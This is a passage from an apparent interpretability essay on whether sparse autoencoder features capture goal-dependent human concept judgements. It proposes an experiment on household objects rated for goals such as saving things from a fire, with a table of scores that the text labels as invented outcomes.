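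Larger dictionaries sometimes matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. For TopK SAEs trained on the birds, the response to edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply, while the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 features. A larger dictionary has more features that could match human ratings by chance, so it could seem to predict those ratings better without better representing the properties behind them.

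### Discovering concepts and detecting known ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that people have often tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the wrong job, because there are better tools when the researcher already knows the concept. They cite a study by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues with 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE codes did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations, even when data was scarce or some labels were wrong. In a second study of 500 concepts, four simple methods beat SAEs at detection, and prompting and further training beat them at steering.

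Their explanation is that an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activation. This is plausible but incomplete, because an SAE's encoder can also help a readout by combining properties. The results suggest these gains are usually too small to make up for the loss.

SAEs do better when nobody knows which concepts to look for. In one project, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on representations of the headlines, picked the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, and human raters found them more helpful. An unreliable feature causes mistakes when used as a detector, but it matters less here because researchers can check each hypothesis against new data.

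With an ad hoc category, such as things to save from a fire, the researcher knows the goal but not which properties make an object suit it. A readout from activations will probably predict which objects people would save at least as well as a dictionary will. If the dictionary did slightly worse, that wouldn't mean that fixed features can't capture the category. The dictionary would be more useful for finding the reasons for people's choices. A researcher might expect value and portability to matter, and discover that a feature for gifts from relatives also predicts the ratings. They could then check this by asking people about a new set of objects, half of them gifts.

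### A test with several goals

A test against human judgements has to make the context explicit. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives the example of "apple", "orange" and "android". Android is the odd one out if the subject is fruit, but orange is if the subject is operating systems. Existing studies already vary the context for the same items. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), people and models judged which of two things was more like a third, either in size or in kind. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) uses odd-one-out choices that people make in relation to a context image. A goal such as "clear out the house" would be a harder test than an instruction to compare sizes, because it doesn't name the property that matters.

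Suppose that people rate 60 household objects for how well they suit each of eight goals, including saving things from a fire, holding a garage sale, holding a door open and carrying things upstairs. Each person sees only one goal and rates the objects one at a time. The researchers use 40 objects and six goals to fit their readouts, and keep the rest for testing. They then compare four ways of predicting the ratings:

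1. One readout for all goals. The model reads a neutral sentence about each object, and a single set of weights turns the object's code into a rating. The predicted order is the same for every goal, and adding features for the goal to the weighted sum couldn't change it.
2. A readout for each goal. The codes are the same as before, but the researchers fit new weights to the ratings for each goal.
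3. The goal in the prompt. The model reads about the goal before it reads about the object, so the object's activation can reflect both. The dictionary stays the same, and one set of weights has to work for every goal.
4. A context-conditional method. The prompt again includes the goal and there is one set of weights, but the codes come from a method such as Temporal Feature Analysis, which also uses the activations of earlier tokens.

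For comparison, the researchers also fit dense probes, readouts that use all of an activation's numbers instead of a sparse code. The comparison needs one kind of probe for the neutral sentences, with new weights for each goal, and another for the prompts that include the goal, with the same weights for every goal.

The score is the rank correlation between predicted and average human ratings for the 20 new objects, calculated separately for each goal and then averaged across goals. People rate most objects low as doorstops, so pooling the goals would raise the score of a predictor that did the same, even if its ratings didn't distinguish good doorstops from bad ones.

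Disagreement between people limits the highest possible score. If the average ratings from two halves of the raters correlate at 0.68, the reliability of the average across all raters is 2 × 0.68 / (1 + 0.68), or 0.81. Even a model that perfectly captured what people have in common would then correlate with the average ratings at only about √0.81, or 0.90.

All the scores in this table are invented. Each column is a possible outcome of the experiment.

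| Predictor | Ratings supply the weights | Model combines goal and object | Dictionary loses the result | Model lacks the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One readout, neutral sentence | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Readout for each goal, neutral sentence | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| One readout, goal in the prompt | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Context-conditional method | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
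| Dense probe for each goal, neutral sentence | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| One dense probe, goal in the prompt | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Limit set by human agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the weights come from the human ratings, the dictionary contains the relevant properties, but nothing at the object's position indicates which of them the goal makes important. This result would support the view that people reweight a fixed list of properties, but it wouldn't explain how a goal sets the weights. The model might still combine the goal with the object somewhere else, such as at the end of the prompt, so the researchers would have to try several positions and layers.

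A fixed dictionary does best when the model has already combined goal and object to compute how well each object fits the goal. One list of features and one readout then follow people's judgements as the goal changes, and a context-conditional method adds almost nothing.

If the dense probe reproduces the result but the dictionary doesn't, the information is in the activation, but a weighted sum of the SAE's codes doesn't recover it. A better SAE might fix this, so the researchers should try several sizes and kinds before concluding that the fixed list is the problem. If the model lacks the knowledge, even the dense probes fail, and we can't learn much about dictionaries from the experiment. This could happen with goals that depend on colour, such as finding something to match the curtains.

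The readout for each goal scores nearly the same in the first three columns, so a study that used only this method couldn't distinguish them. But if this readout does badly and the same dictionary does well with the goal in the prompt, the neutral sentences probably left out properties that come to mind only in the right setting, such as a basketball's ability to float.

### How a good score could mislead

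Good predictions for new objects don't show that the model itself encodes what a goal requires, because a readout fitted to that goal has learned this from people's ratings. For example, *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) derived a short list of dimensions from word associations. The same dimensions predicted people's ratings of words on nine scales, but the researchers fitted a separate readout to each scale.

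The researchers can use the two goals they held out to compare the methods. They can't fit new weights for a goal without ratings for it, but a single readout can still make predictions from prompts that include the goal. They should also repeat the experiment with an untrained dictionary, as Klotz and colleagues did, and give every method the same number of ratings to learn from. Otherwise the single readout would learn from six times as many ratings as each separate readout.

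A feature can also respond to shared words rather than shared meaning. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a feature that responds to the wrong word because of its spelling. With the goal in the prompt, a feature might respond to "lamp" after "garage sale" only because the two often occur together, or to "doorstop" because the goal mentions a door. Pairs of goals with nearly the same words but opposite requirements would expose this. For example, "things to sell before we move" and "things not to sell before we move" differ by one word, but people should rank the objects differently for each. The researchers could also describe a goal in a short story that never names it, as Barsalou did, and check whether the predictions stay the same.

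Finally, a model can match human ratings without using concepts as people do. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared 21 language models with people on two tasks. When the models rated how strongly they associated words with 14 dimensions, the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, close to the limit of about 0.78. When the models had to come up with a word's properties themselves, the best correlation was about 0.37, against a limit of 0.97. Good ratings are therefore weak evidence that a model would produce the same properties as people when not prompted with them. A readout that predicts those ratings is even weaker evidence, because the model may never compute anything like it.

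To test whether the model uses the features, the researchers could ask it to choose objects for each goal, then remove the features that the readout relies on and ask again. If a feature for weight matters to its choice of doorstop, removing that feature should make the model less likely to choose the toolbox for holding the door and more likely to choose it for carrying upstairs. Its choices for goals where weight doesn't matter should stay much the same, and removing random features of similar strength should have little effect on any of its choices.
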